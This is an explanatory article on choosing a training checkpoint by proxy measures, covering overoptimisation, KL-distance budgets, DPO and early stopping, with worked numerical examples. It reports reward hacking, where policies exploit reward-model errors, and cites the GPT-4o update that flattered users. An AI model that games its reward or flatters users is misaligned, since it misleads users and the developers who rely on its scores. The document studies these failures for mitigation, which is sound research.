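# Choosing the final training checkpoint without the test signal: selection by proxy and overoptimisation

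## The choice of a checkpoint and what can go wrong with it

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at one point in training. A training run usually produces several checkpoints, and developers have to choose which one to keep. Often they can't measure the quality that matters when they make this choice, so they rely on a substitute they can measure, which may favour the wrong checkpoint.

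### Where the checkpoints come from

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the training data pair each input with a desired output, and each step adjusts the weights slightly to make that output more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own outputs, a scorer gives each a numerical reward, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes this cycle as sample, grade, update. The cycle repeats until the training data run out, unless the developer stops the job at a chosen checkpoint.

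The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a distribution over outputs for each input. The scorer can be a simple program that compares an answer with the known correct one. Where no such program exists, the scorer is often a reward model, a separate model that developers train on people's preferences between outputs.

Training software saves the model's weights at intervals as checkpoints. Google Cloud's *Use checkpoints in Gemini model tuning* gives typical numbers: roughly one checkpoint per epoch (a full pass through the training data) for jobs of under ten epochs, and around ten evenly spaced checkpoints for longer jobs. The final checkpoint is the default, though the user can pick an earlier one. A developer who never considers the choice therefore still follows a rule, which is to keep the last checkpoint.

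### Why the test signal may be missing

The test signal is the measure a developer cares about but does not have when choosing the checkpoint. The most common reason is that it takes too much time and money to collect. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work tasks, experts from the relevant occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, and the average comparison took over an hour. Grading ten checkpoints on the benchmark's 220 public tasks, with one comparison per task, would therefore take more than 2,200 hours, over a year of one expert's working time. A developer might do that once, for a model about to ship, but hardly for every candidate in every run. Expert grading is far too slow for use within reinforcement learning, where the training loop needs a score for each output. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives this as the reason for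 reward models. People have to check carefully whether a response is helpful or accurate, so the company trained a model to predict their preferences and used the predictions instead.

Spending more money does not always help, though. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses tasks that lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a body of experiments implies about a model's safety. Hiring more graders for such a task averages out their individual errors but does not remove the errors they share. The same paper notes that nobody can safely test whether an advanced model would misbehave if it were deployed where it could do serious harm.

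The test signal may also arrive too late to guide the choice of checkpoint. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model has patients whom the developer never saw, and *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) lists medical systems that learned from one hospital's data and then failed at others. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) addresses a harder case, in which past decisions also determine whose outcomes are observed. A lender, for example, never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Before deployment, the developer then has outcomes for only part of a population, and that population differs from the one the model will be used on.

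### Proxies, selection rules and the gap

A proxy is any available measure that replaces the test signal in training or selection. The obvious one is the training reward, which the run already produces. Another is the distance between the policy and the model it started from, usually expressed as a KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A developer might also use a small set of labelled validation examples kept out of training, or the probabilities that the model assigns to its own answers. A further option is a second evaluator, which scores outputs only to choose or reject checkpoints and does not contribute to the training reward.

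A selection rule is a procedure, fixed before anyone sees the results, that maps the available signals to one checkpoint. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, represent a finished run as a list of checkpoints $c_1, \dots, c_T$. The rule computes a signal for each checkpoint and takes the one with the best value, choosing at random among exact ties. The rule "keep the last" always returns $c_T$ and needs no signal.

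Every rule for choosing a checkpoint assumes something about how its signal relates to what one wants. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard model selection as a learning problem in its own right, at least as hard as fitting the model, and they call a training method incomplete if it doesn't include a way to select the model.

The yardstick is oracle selection, which means choosing the checkpoint with the best test signal. Only hindsight permits it. If $U(c)$ is the test signal of checkpoint $c$, and the rule chose $\hat{c}$, the selection gap is

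$$\text{gap} = \max_{t} U(c_t) - U(\hat{c}).$$

The gap is zero when the rule picks the best checkpoint, and it cannot be negative. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, divide this difference by the best value to get a proportion. The gaps below are plain differences.

Oracle selection, which picks the checkpoint with the highest test score, is harmless as a yardstick. Publishing that score as a result is misleading, because there may be no usable selection rule that can reach it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask researchers to label such results openly. The practice is hard to police because most papers on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (rewards that a program can check) leave the choice of checkpoint unspecified, according to *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026).

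### A run with five checkpoints

In an invented reinforcement learning run, each of five checkpoints has three scores, all on the same scale from 0 to 1. The developer sees the first two columns of scores and learns the last only afterwards.

| Checkpoint | Training reward | Second evaluator | Test signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
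| 4 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The best checkpoint is number 3, with a test signal of 0.64. Four simple rules all miss it:

| Rule | Checkpoint kept | Test signal | Selection gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the last | 5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Highest training reward | 5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Highest second-evaluator score | 4 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Always stop at the second | 2 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

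The training reward never falls here, so choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward means keeping the last one, even though it looks like a more careful rule. This will be common in reinforcement learning, since the training aims to raise that reward.

From checkpoint 3 onwards the run shows overoptimisation, which is training past the point where further gains on the proxy lower the test signal. Between checkpoints 3 and 5 the reward rises by another 0.08 while the test signal falls by 0.14. The reward column alone does not show where the test signal starts to fall. Experimenters have traced this rise and fall in synthetic experiments using a gold reward, a score that stands in for the test signal and is used only to study the outcome.

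"Always stop at the second" leaves a gap for the opposite reason: it stops too early. At checkpoint 2 the proxy and the test signal are still rising together, so there is no overoptimisation, but the rule misses the 0.05 that one more stretch of training would have gained. A rule that always stopped at checkpoint 1 would have a gap of 0.17, larger than the gap from training to the end, so stopping early is not always safer. The gap alone doesn't show whether the chosen checkpoint came too early or too late.

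A constant error in a proxy does not change which checkpoint it selects. If the training reward overstated the test signal by 0.03 at every checkpoint, both would peak at the same checkpoint and the gap would be zero. The overstatement does harm because it grows, from 0.03 at checkpoints 1 and 2 to 0.06, 0.14 and 0.28 at checkpoints 3, 4 and 5. The second evaluator overstates checkpoint 5 by 0.08, but this is harmless because it still ranks that checkpoint below checkpoint 4. Its only harmful error is to score checkpoint 4 above checkpoint 3 by 0.01, a margin that could be due to chance if it scored few examples.

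The rules so far choose among the checkpoints of a finished run. Early stopping instead ends training when a criterion is met. The "always stop at the second" rule would keep the same checkpoint either way, but the difference can matter for rules that depend on a signal. In the common version of early stopping that Apicella and colleagues describe, training ends once the signal has failed to improve for a set number of consecutive epochs, called the patience, and the best checkpoint up to then is kept.

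Suppose the second evaluator had, by bad luck, given checkpoint 3 a score of 0.59 instead of 0.63. With a patience of one checkpoint, training ends right there, because 0.59 is no improvement on 0.60. The developer keeps checkpoint 2, for a gap of 0.05 measured against the full run. Checkpoint 4 never comes into existence. Had training gone on to the end, the same evaluator with the same unlucky score would have picked checkpoint 4, for a gap of 0.03. In exchange, early stopping saves the computing time for the last two stretches. (It also hides its own cost: a developer who really stops never learns what the later checkpoints would have been.)

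A selection rule can at most find the best checkpoint in a run, which here scores 0.64. If a better reward would have produced a checkpoint at 0.75, no rule for choosing among these five can recover it. A small gap is therefore not evidence of a good model. If all five checkpoints had scored 0.50, every rule would have a gap of zero, but every checkpoint would be worse than the one chosen above using the second evaluator. Saving checkpoints more often can help a little if the peak falls between two of them, but it also adds candidates that the rule could wrongly choose.

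### Overfitting and exploiting the proxy

The training reward at checkpoint 5 is 0.78 and the test signal is 0.50. Two different faults could cause this gap, and the usual precaution of testing on fresh examples detects only one of them.

One fault is overfitting, in which the policy has fitted the particular training examples, perhaps by memorising answers, and has learned little that carries over. Its score under the same reward then drops on new prompts of the same sort. The other fault is in the reward model, which may overrate certain kinds of answer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions long, confident answers and even the repetition of certain rare tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). A policy that has learned to produce such answers also produces them on new prompts, and its score stays high because the same reward model overrates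 them there too.

With the numbers of the example one can write the difference as a sum:

$$\underbrace{0.78 - 0.50}_{0.28} = (0.78 - F) + (F - 0.50),$$

where $F$ is the reward that checkpoint 5 earns on fresh prompts. The first bracket is what fresh examples reveal. If $F$ comes out at 0.60, overfitting accounts for 0.18, and an error of 0.10 in the proxy remains. If $F$ comes out at 0.78, the check has found nothing at all, and the whole 0.28 is still there. The developer cannot tell these apart from a clean bill of health by looking at $F$ alone, because the second bracket contains the test signal.

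In his lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert calls overoptimisation a problem of measurement rather than generalisation. The policy does get better at the proxy, even on validation data, so detecting the fault requires a score with different errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore calls for checking a high reward-model score against human judgements held out from training before trusting it. If those judgements are too expensive to collect for each checkpoint, the next option is a second evaluator, which helps to the extent that it does not share the reward model's mistakes.

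The underlying principle is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Its popular form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the example, the reward is a decent guide up to checkpoint 3, while the policy can still raise it by giving better answers. After that, the easiest way to raise it further is to exploit the reward's errors. The law's wording is a little too strong for checkpoint selection, because a proxy can serve as a target for quite a while before it stops being useful, and how long it remains useful matters a lot.

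In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had used an additional reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company suspected that this and other changes had together weakened the reward that had been limiting flattery. Before the launch, the update had done well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Such trials rely on aggregate measures that include the same ratings, so although the users were new, OpenAI was judging the update partly by a signal it had already trained the model to improve. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight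 to the favourable results and launched the update.

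## Stopping at a fixed distance from the starting model

A developer who trusts none of the available scores can still measure how far training has moved the policy from the starting model. The developer can set a maximum distance, known as the KL budget, before the run and keep the last checkpoint within it. This rule needs no labels or evaluator, but the budget is hard to choose.

For a prompt $x$, the KL divergence between the trained policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is

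$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\ln \pi(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

To estimate the KL divergence of the trained policy from the starting model, one samples outputs $y$ from the trained policy, subtracts the log-probability of each under the starting model from its log-probability under the trained policy, and averages the differences. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At 10 nats, a typical output is about 22,000 times ($e^{10}$) as probable under the trained policy as under the starting model.

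Limiting distance is a plausible approach because a reward model's training pairs usually come from the starting model or a closely related one, so its scores are most reliable on outputs that such a model would produce. As the policy moves away from the starting model, it produces more outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, and some of these get high scores despite being poor.

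### Two curves for the gold reward

Much of the later work builds on measurements from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for tracing whole curves, so Gao et al. used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels (holding back a tenth for validation), optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the 6B model, whose score is called the gold reward. In real projects, the labels themselves may not match what people want, and this design leaves out that source of error.

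They optimised using reinforcement learning, with no penalty on distance in most runs, and best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ outputs for each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n has no checkpoints because it doesn't change the weights, but $n$ corresponds to the amount of training, and the distance can be calculated directly from it as $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold reward set to zero at the start, the fitted laws are

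$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mainly to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar outputs, and the shortfall in $\alpha$ to ordinary noise in the reward model's scores.

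They found both formulas by trial on their own data, which is weak support for a law. The best-of-n formula has stronger support because they fixed it after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the gold reward up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, they could only fit the formula to the early part of curves they already had and check it against the rest.

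The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the origin, because its slope there is infinite. Replacing $\ln d$ with $\ln(1+d)$ fixes this, but that version extrapolated worse. Because of the infinite slope, the formula always predicts that the gold reward will rise at first and then peak, whatever the constants are. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points to work on optimisation at inference time in which the true reward can also improve throughout, fall from the beginning, or fall and then recover. Fitting the formula to a run will therefore give a best stopping distance even if the run has no such point.

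A distance limit that suits one method may also not suit another. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward, so a limit set for one doesn't carry over to the other. Gao and colleagues explain that a change unrelated to the reward still adds to the distance, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot and add very little. If the proxy's errors have heavy tails, with enormous scores for a few rare outputs, then even under a very tight limit the gain in proxy reward may come entirely from those errors.

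### The cost of missing the best distance

To find the top of the reinforcement learning curve, set its slope to zero:

$$R_{\text{RL}}'(d) = \alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right).$$

At this distance $\alpha - \beta \ln d^* = \beta$, so the peak gain is $\beta d^*$. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which gives $d^* = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and a peak gain of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. (A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the highest best-of-n score. That is the distance at which the highest score occurs.)

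Now suppose a reinforcement learning run stops at $k$ times the best distance. Then

$$R_{\text{RL}}(kd^*) = kd^*\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d^* - \beta \ln k) = \beta d^* \cdot k(1 - \ln k).$$

Dividing by the peak gain leaves $k(1-\ln k)$. Both constants cancel, so the fraction of the peak gain that is kept depends only on $k$, the ratio of the chosen budget to the best one. The same steps for best-of-n give $k(2-k)$.

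| Distance, relative to the best | KL divergence, relative to the best | Gain kept, reinforcement learning | Gain kept, best-of-n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 60% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% | 75% |
| 0.71 | 0.5 | 95% | 91% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.41 | 2 | 92% | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% | 0% |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 0% | −195% |

The reinforcement learning curve is flat near its peak. A KL budget that is wrong by a factor of two loses 5 to 8% of the gain, so calibrating it finely helps little.

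For larger errors, stopping too late loses more than stopping too early. Stopping at half the best distance gives up 15% of the gain, while stopping at double gives up 39%. Stopping too early can lose at most the whole gain. At $e$ times the best distance the whole gain is already lost, and beyond that the policy is worse than the starting model, with no limit in the formula on how much worse.

This asymmetry holds when the stopping distance is wrong by a ratio. When it is wrong by a fixed amount, the asymmetry is slightly reversed. A run that stops at 1.5 times the best distance keeps 89% of the gain, while one that stops at 0.5 times keeps 85%. Ratios are the better guide here because the best distance depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, which makes it hard to estimate. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 3, the best distance is 7.4, and a 30% increase in $\beta$ halves it to 3.7.

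Suppose a developer thinks the best distance is equally likely to be 5 or 20. A budget of 10, the geometric mean, keeps 61% of the possible gain if the best distance is 5 and 85% if it is 20, an average of 73%. The budget with the highest average is 6.6, which keeps 95% and 70% respectively. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to set the budget low, assuming that losing a given fraction of the gain is equally bad in either case. But if $\beta$ is the same in both cases, the peak at 20 is four times as high as the peak at 5, and a budget of 10 gives the highest expected gold reward. A low budget is right for a developer who wants to avoid a bad outcome relative to what was possible, but less clearly right for one who wants to maximise expected gold reward.

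The best-of-n column makes overshooting look like a bigger practical risk than it is. If the best distance is 1.5, reaching it takes about 25 samples per prompt, and doubling it would take about 22,000, which nobody would do by accident. Reinforcement learning, however, can double the distance just by running for longer.

### What a budget carries over to another run

Calibrating a distance budget requires measuring the test signal, or a good stand-in for it, during at least one earlier run. The stopping rule is useful only if that budget still works for later runs that differ in some way.

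Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same too. They had expected the larger policy to overoptimise faster. They acknowledge that two sizes provide only thin evidence.

The best stopping distance depends on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, a constant $\alpha$ worked across reward-model sizes, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. With $\alpha$ fixed, a smaller $\beta$ means a larger best distance. A distance budget calibrated with a small reward model therefore stops training too early with a larger one, while a budget calibrated with a large reward model lets training go too far with a smaller one. Stopping too early is the less harmful mistake.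 More preference data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but the constants followed no equally clean trend, so one can't calculate the new budget from the old. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance at predicting the labels, so optimising against them gains little at any distance.

A later experiment casts doubt on using the same distance for policies of different sizes. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with a bonus for varied outputs instead of a penalty on distance. The 1B and 6.9B models moved steadily away from the starting model without immediate collapse, but the 2.8B model was severely overoptimised at similar distances. They conclude that workable KL budgets are "inherently model-dependent". However, each configuration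 ran only once, so the 2.8B model's worse result could be chance. In the standard recipe they describe, the reward model starts from the same fine-tuned model as the policy. If they followed it here, each policy had a different reward model, whereas Gao and colleagues held the reward model fixed.

### Training directly on preferences

Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on pairs of a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best known of them, the loss for a pair is

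$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\lambda\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model (normally the starting one), and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the policy closer to it. Since there is no learned scorer to exploit, one might hope that overoptimisation would disappear.

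Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters on Reddit summaries using DPO, IPO and SLiC, three related methods with differently shaped losses. They tried seven values of $\lambda$ for each, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the ones in the dataset. The win rate rose with distance from the starting model and then fell. Only the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

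With a small $\lambda$, and so a wide budget, the models did best within the first quarter of an epoch and then got worse. A run that saves one checkpoint per epoch, as Google Cloud's service roughly does for short jobs, therefore saves its first checkpoint after the peak.

The reinforcement learning law of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates surprisingly well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. At double the best distance, 61% of the gain remains under the reinforcement learning law and none remains under the quadratic in $d$. It is therefore quite uncertain how much gain these methods lose when the budget is too wide.

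Under the same settings, the 1B model moved much farther from the starting model than the others and began to overoptimise almost at once, while the 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimisation. I think this is consistent with the finding that policy size hardly moves the peak, because in DPO the policy is also its own reward model, with $\lambda \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the implied reward.

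 A bigger policy is then also a bigger reward model, and reward-model size did move the peak.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the preference data, which cover a tiny share of possible outputs and allow many different policies to achieve the same loss. Their smallest example has three possible responses, and the data contain only two comparisons, both between the first and second responses, with opposite results. The loss is equally low for a policy that splits its probability between those two responses and for one that puts all of it on the third, which appears in no comparison.

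Methods with no reference model have no natural starting point for measuring KL. *RePO* (2025) presents one such method and fits the same law, but defines $d$ as the average margin between the rewards of winning and losing outputs in a batch. A developer could set a budget for this margin, but would need to calibrate it separately.

### Penalising distance during training

A developer can limit the distance during training, instead of choosing a checkpoint by its distance, by subtracting $\lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})$ from the reward. The policy then settles where moving further would add more to the penalty than to the proxy reward.

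Gao and colleagues compared runs with different values of the penalty weight $\lambda$, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2B parameters each. When they plotted gold reward against distance from the starting model, all the runs fell on the same curve. A heavier penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance but did not raise the gold reward at a given distance, so it affected the gold reward like early stopping. If this holds generally, the checkpoints of a single unpenalised run already include the gold rewards that a series of penalised runs would produce.

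At a given distance from the starting model, the penalised runs had higher proxy reward than the unpenalised runs but no more gold reward, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was wider. A plausible reason is that the penalty discourages moving away from the starting model, so the policy moves mostly in directions that increase proxy reward. Comparing a penalised run with an unpenalised one by proxy reward at equal distance would therefore favour the penalised run, even though its gold reward is no higher.

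Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (the settings of the training procedure), which they mostly left at their defaults. Their reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version. This slows drift from the starting model and, for reasons they don't know, seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty.

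More recent experiments give stronger reasons to doubt that distance determines the gold reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) again used a large reward model as the gold standard. At regular intervals, they reset the penalty's reference model to the current policy so that the policy could keep moving. For a 1B model, no fixed penalty weight matched the resets on a plot of gold reward against distance from the original model. The gold reward model scored the 1B model's summaries above the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a fixed penalty. With resets, two other models improved by 8 and 16 percentage points, and a fourth was half a point worse.

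In theory, several rounds of resetting should lead to the same optimal policy as one run with a proportionately weaker penalty. But weakening the penalty did not reproduce the gain from resetting, so how the policy is trained must also matter. Ackermann and colleagues argue that long training between resets moves the policy into flat regions, where small changes in the weights barely alter the reward, and that reward models are more accurate there. Whatever the explanation, two policies at the same distance can differ greatly in quality, and a distance limit calibrated for one training recipe may be wrong for another.

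*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. Its method keeps the policy to the kinds of outputs on which the reward model was trained, without directly limiting distance. The gold reward held up at larger distances than it did with a KL penalty of any weight. One can picture the reward model's reliable region as an irregular shape around the starting policy, and a distance limit as a circle. A circle small enough to stay inside the shape excludes good policies that are farther away in a safe direction, while a larger one includes bad policies.

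A distance limit also does not correct the proxy's faults. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge", which caps the damage. The same paper notes that some large training runs now omit the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues say this happens mostly on tasks with rule-based rewards, and they warn that dropping the penalty risks exploitation when the reward comes from a reward model or a language model acting as judge. Training without the penalty still allows a distance limit, since anyone with the starting weights can compute each checkpoint's distance afterwards.

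A tight limit on distance can also stop training well short of the best result. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models of 0.6B to 8B parameters to write stories, while a second language model of 0.6B to 14B judged which of two stories was better. Their gold standard was a 32B model trained on Reddit votes. They used an online form of DPO, in which the judge compares fresh outputs throughout training, and varied $\lambda$ from 0.1 down to 0.002. The weakest restraint gave the best result, with a peak gold rating of 1,122 points at $\lambda = 0.002$ compared with 357 at $\lambda = 0.1$. The recorded distances, taken from smoothed data, were about 0.89 and 0.06 nats respectively. Going farther was better within the range tested, so the experiment doesn't show where a safe limit would lie.

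### Budgets counted in steps

Counting training steps is even simpler. The rule "always stop at the second checkpoint" in the earlier example was a step budget. In the unpenalised runs of Gao and colleagues, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The table above then applies to step budgets too, so stopping at half the best number of steps keeps about 85% of the gain.

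However, the distance covered per step depends on the settings. The 6B policy in those experiments moved less far than the 1.2B policy in the same number of steps. The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, matters even more. All three of Çağatan and Akgün's models quickly overoptimised at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, while the 1B and 6.9B models trained stably at $10^{-7}$.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of that name, describes a prominent example of a step limit. The second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps and used rewards from preference models only in the last 400. The report explains that more steps with such a reward "may lead to reward hacking". As evidence, it shows a run in which the helpfulness reward model's score kept rising while performance on competitive programming problems fell. This supports having a limit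 but doesn't establish that 400 steps is the right one.

DeepSeek took a different approach to rewards that a program can check. Lambert describes the earlier reinforcement learning on reasoning problems as running "until convergence", and a sister model trained only with rule-based rewards ran for 10,400 steps. In both cases DeepSeek applied a small KL penalty but replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Such a penalty slows the policy's movement without limiting how far it eventually gets from the starting model.

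The story-writing experiments show that a step budget can transfer badly between policies and between judges. With a 4B judge that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, the 4B policy reached its highest gold rating around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130. The 0.6B and 1.7B policies were still near their best at the end of the recorded window, at about step 460. A budget of 320 steps, calibrated on the 4B policy, would have been far too long for the 8B one. With a judge of the same size that gave only its verdict, the 8B policy peaked at step 450. These peaks are measured in steps rather than distance, so they do not directly contradict the finding that policy size does not change the best distance.

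Raychev and colleagues also report how far each run's rating fell from its highest value to its last, which is the selection gap of the rule "keep the last". Over eight matched settings, the drop averaged 60 rating points with verdict-only judges and 130 with reasoning judges. Both figures are probably a little too high, because the highest of about 47 noisy ratings is partly due to luck.

A stopping rule can also use how fast the model is moving away from the starting model, instead of how far it has moved. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a search over training settings that abandons a run when its KL divergence grows by more than a set proportion at each of several consecutive steps. This is meant to save computing time on unstable runs, and the thresholds are deliberately strict so that promising runs survive. The rule would not stop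 a run that drifts slowly into overoptimisation.

### Moving back towards the start after training

The choice of distance can also wait until the run is over. If the policy is the exact optimum for a reward $r$ with penalty weight $\lambda$, its probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses this to mix the two models' output distributions:

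$$\pi_s(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}\right]^{s}.$$

Setting $s = 0$ gives the starting model and $s = 1$ the trained one. Values between 0 and 1 give the policy that a heavier penalty, $\lambda/s$, would have produced, and values above 1 correspond to a lighter penalty. A developer can therefore try many penalty strengths after one training run. If the gold reward depends only on distance, as Gao and colleagues found, all these policies lie on the same curve, and mixing can reach the peak of that curve but not exceed it.

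A cruder alternative is to average the weights themselves, $(1-w)\,\theta_{\text{init}} + w\,\theta_{\text{trained}}$, which yields a single ordinary model. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared model averaging with KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, looking at how much of its earlier ability a model forgets while it learns to satisfy a reward. A larger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging gave a much better trade-off between reward and forgetting. Forgetting is a different problem from overoptimisation, so it remains open whether an averaged model would also have a higher gold reward than a checkpoint at the same distance from the starting model.

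Both techniques add candidates that the run never saved, and some may be better than any of its checkpoints. Without the test signal, a developer still has to take the value of $s$ or $w$ from an earlier run, as with a KL budget, or choose it with another proxy.

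## Signals the training run itself produces

A training run logs the reward at every step and the probabilities the policy assigned to its own outputs. A developer can turn these records into a selection rule with almost no extra work. But the records come from the process whose result the developer wants to check, so a fault in the reward can also distort the choice of checkpoint.

### The last checkpoint, the highest reward and the plateau

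Keeping the last checkpoint sacrifices no test performance if the test signal is still rising, or has levelled off, when training ends. But the last checkpoint can be worse than an earlier one even when the reward has no faults to exploit. In reinforcement learning the policy produces its own training data, so a bad update leads to worse data for the next one, and performance can drop suddenly.

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports one run in which the checkpoint with the best validation score beat the last one, and another in which the two performed about the same. Both runs used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several outputs for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, a 7B model won 87.4% of unseen games at step 460, its validation peak, and 81.1% at step 500,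 the last step. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a 1.5B model succeeded on 61.2% of tasks at its validation peak and 61.9% at the end, with standard errors of about one point.

In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) also found, on simulated control tasks, that the final policy, or the best of those evaluated at intervals, could be much worse than the best policy the run had passed through. They recommend separate evaluations within a fixed computing budget, and point out that scores from training data tend to overstate a policy's performance.

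While the training reward is still rising, choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward means keeping the last one. Once the reward levels off, which checkpoint has the highest reward is largely a matter of luck. *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026) describes a policy for balancing a humanoid robot on one leg. Its training reward levelled off once the policy could follow the reference motions. Success on the validation benchmark swung widely between neighbouring checkpoints and was essentially uncorrelated with the reward. The best of several hundred checkpoints, at step 262,000, was neither the last nor the one with the highest reward.

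The robot's developers found that checkpoint by running all of them on the benchmark. This is oracle selection with respect to the benchmark, and luck inflates the winner's score. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for simulated humanoids, tested about 20 checkpoints per run, with 100 trials for each. The best checkpoint beat the average of the last five by 5.5 to 13.6 percentage points, depending on the training method. Chance alone could produce much of this gap. If all 20 checkpoints had a true success rate of 50%, each measured rate would have a standard error of 5 points, and the highest would be about 9 points too high on average. *BiGym 2.0* therefore reports the average of the last five, which nobody can adjust after seeing the results. This is a fair summary of a run, but it doesn't determine which of the five to deploy.

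A plateau rule ends training when the proxy reward stops improving. This saves computing time, because the policy then has little more to gain from the proxy. During overoptimisation, however, the proxy keeps rising after the test signal has peaked, so the rule ends training too late.

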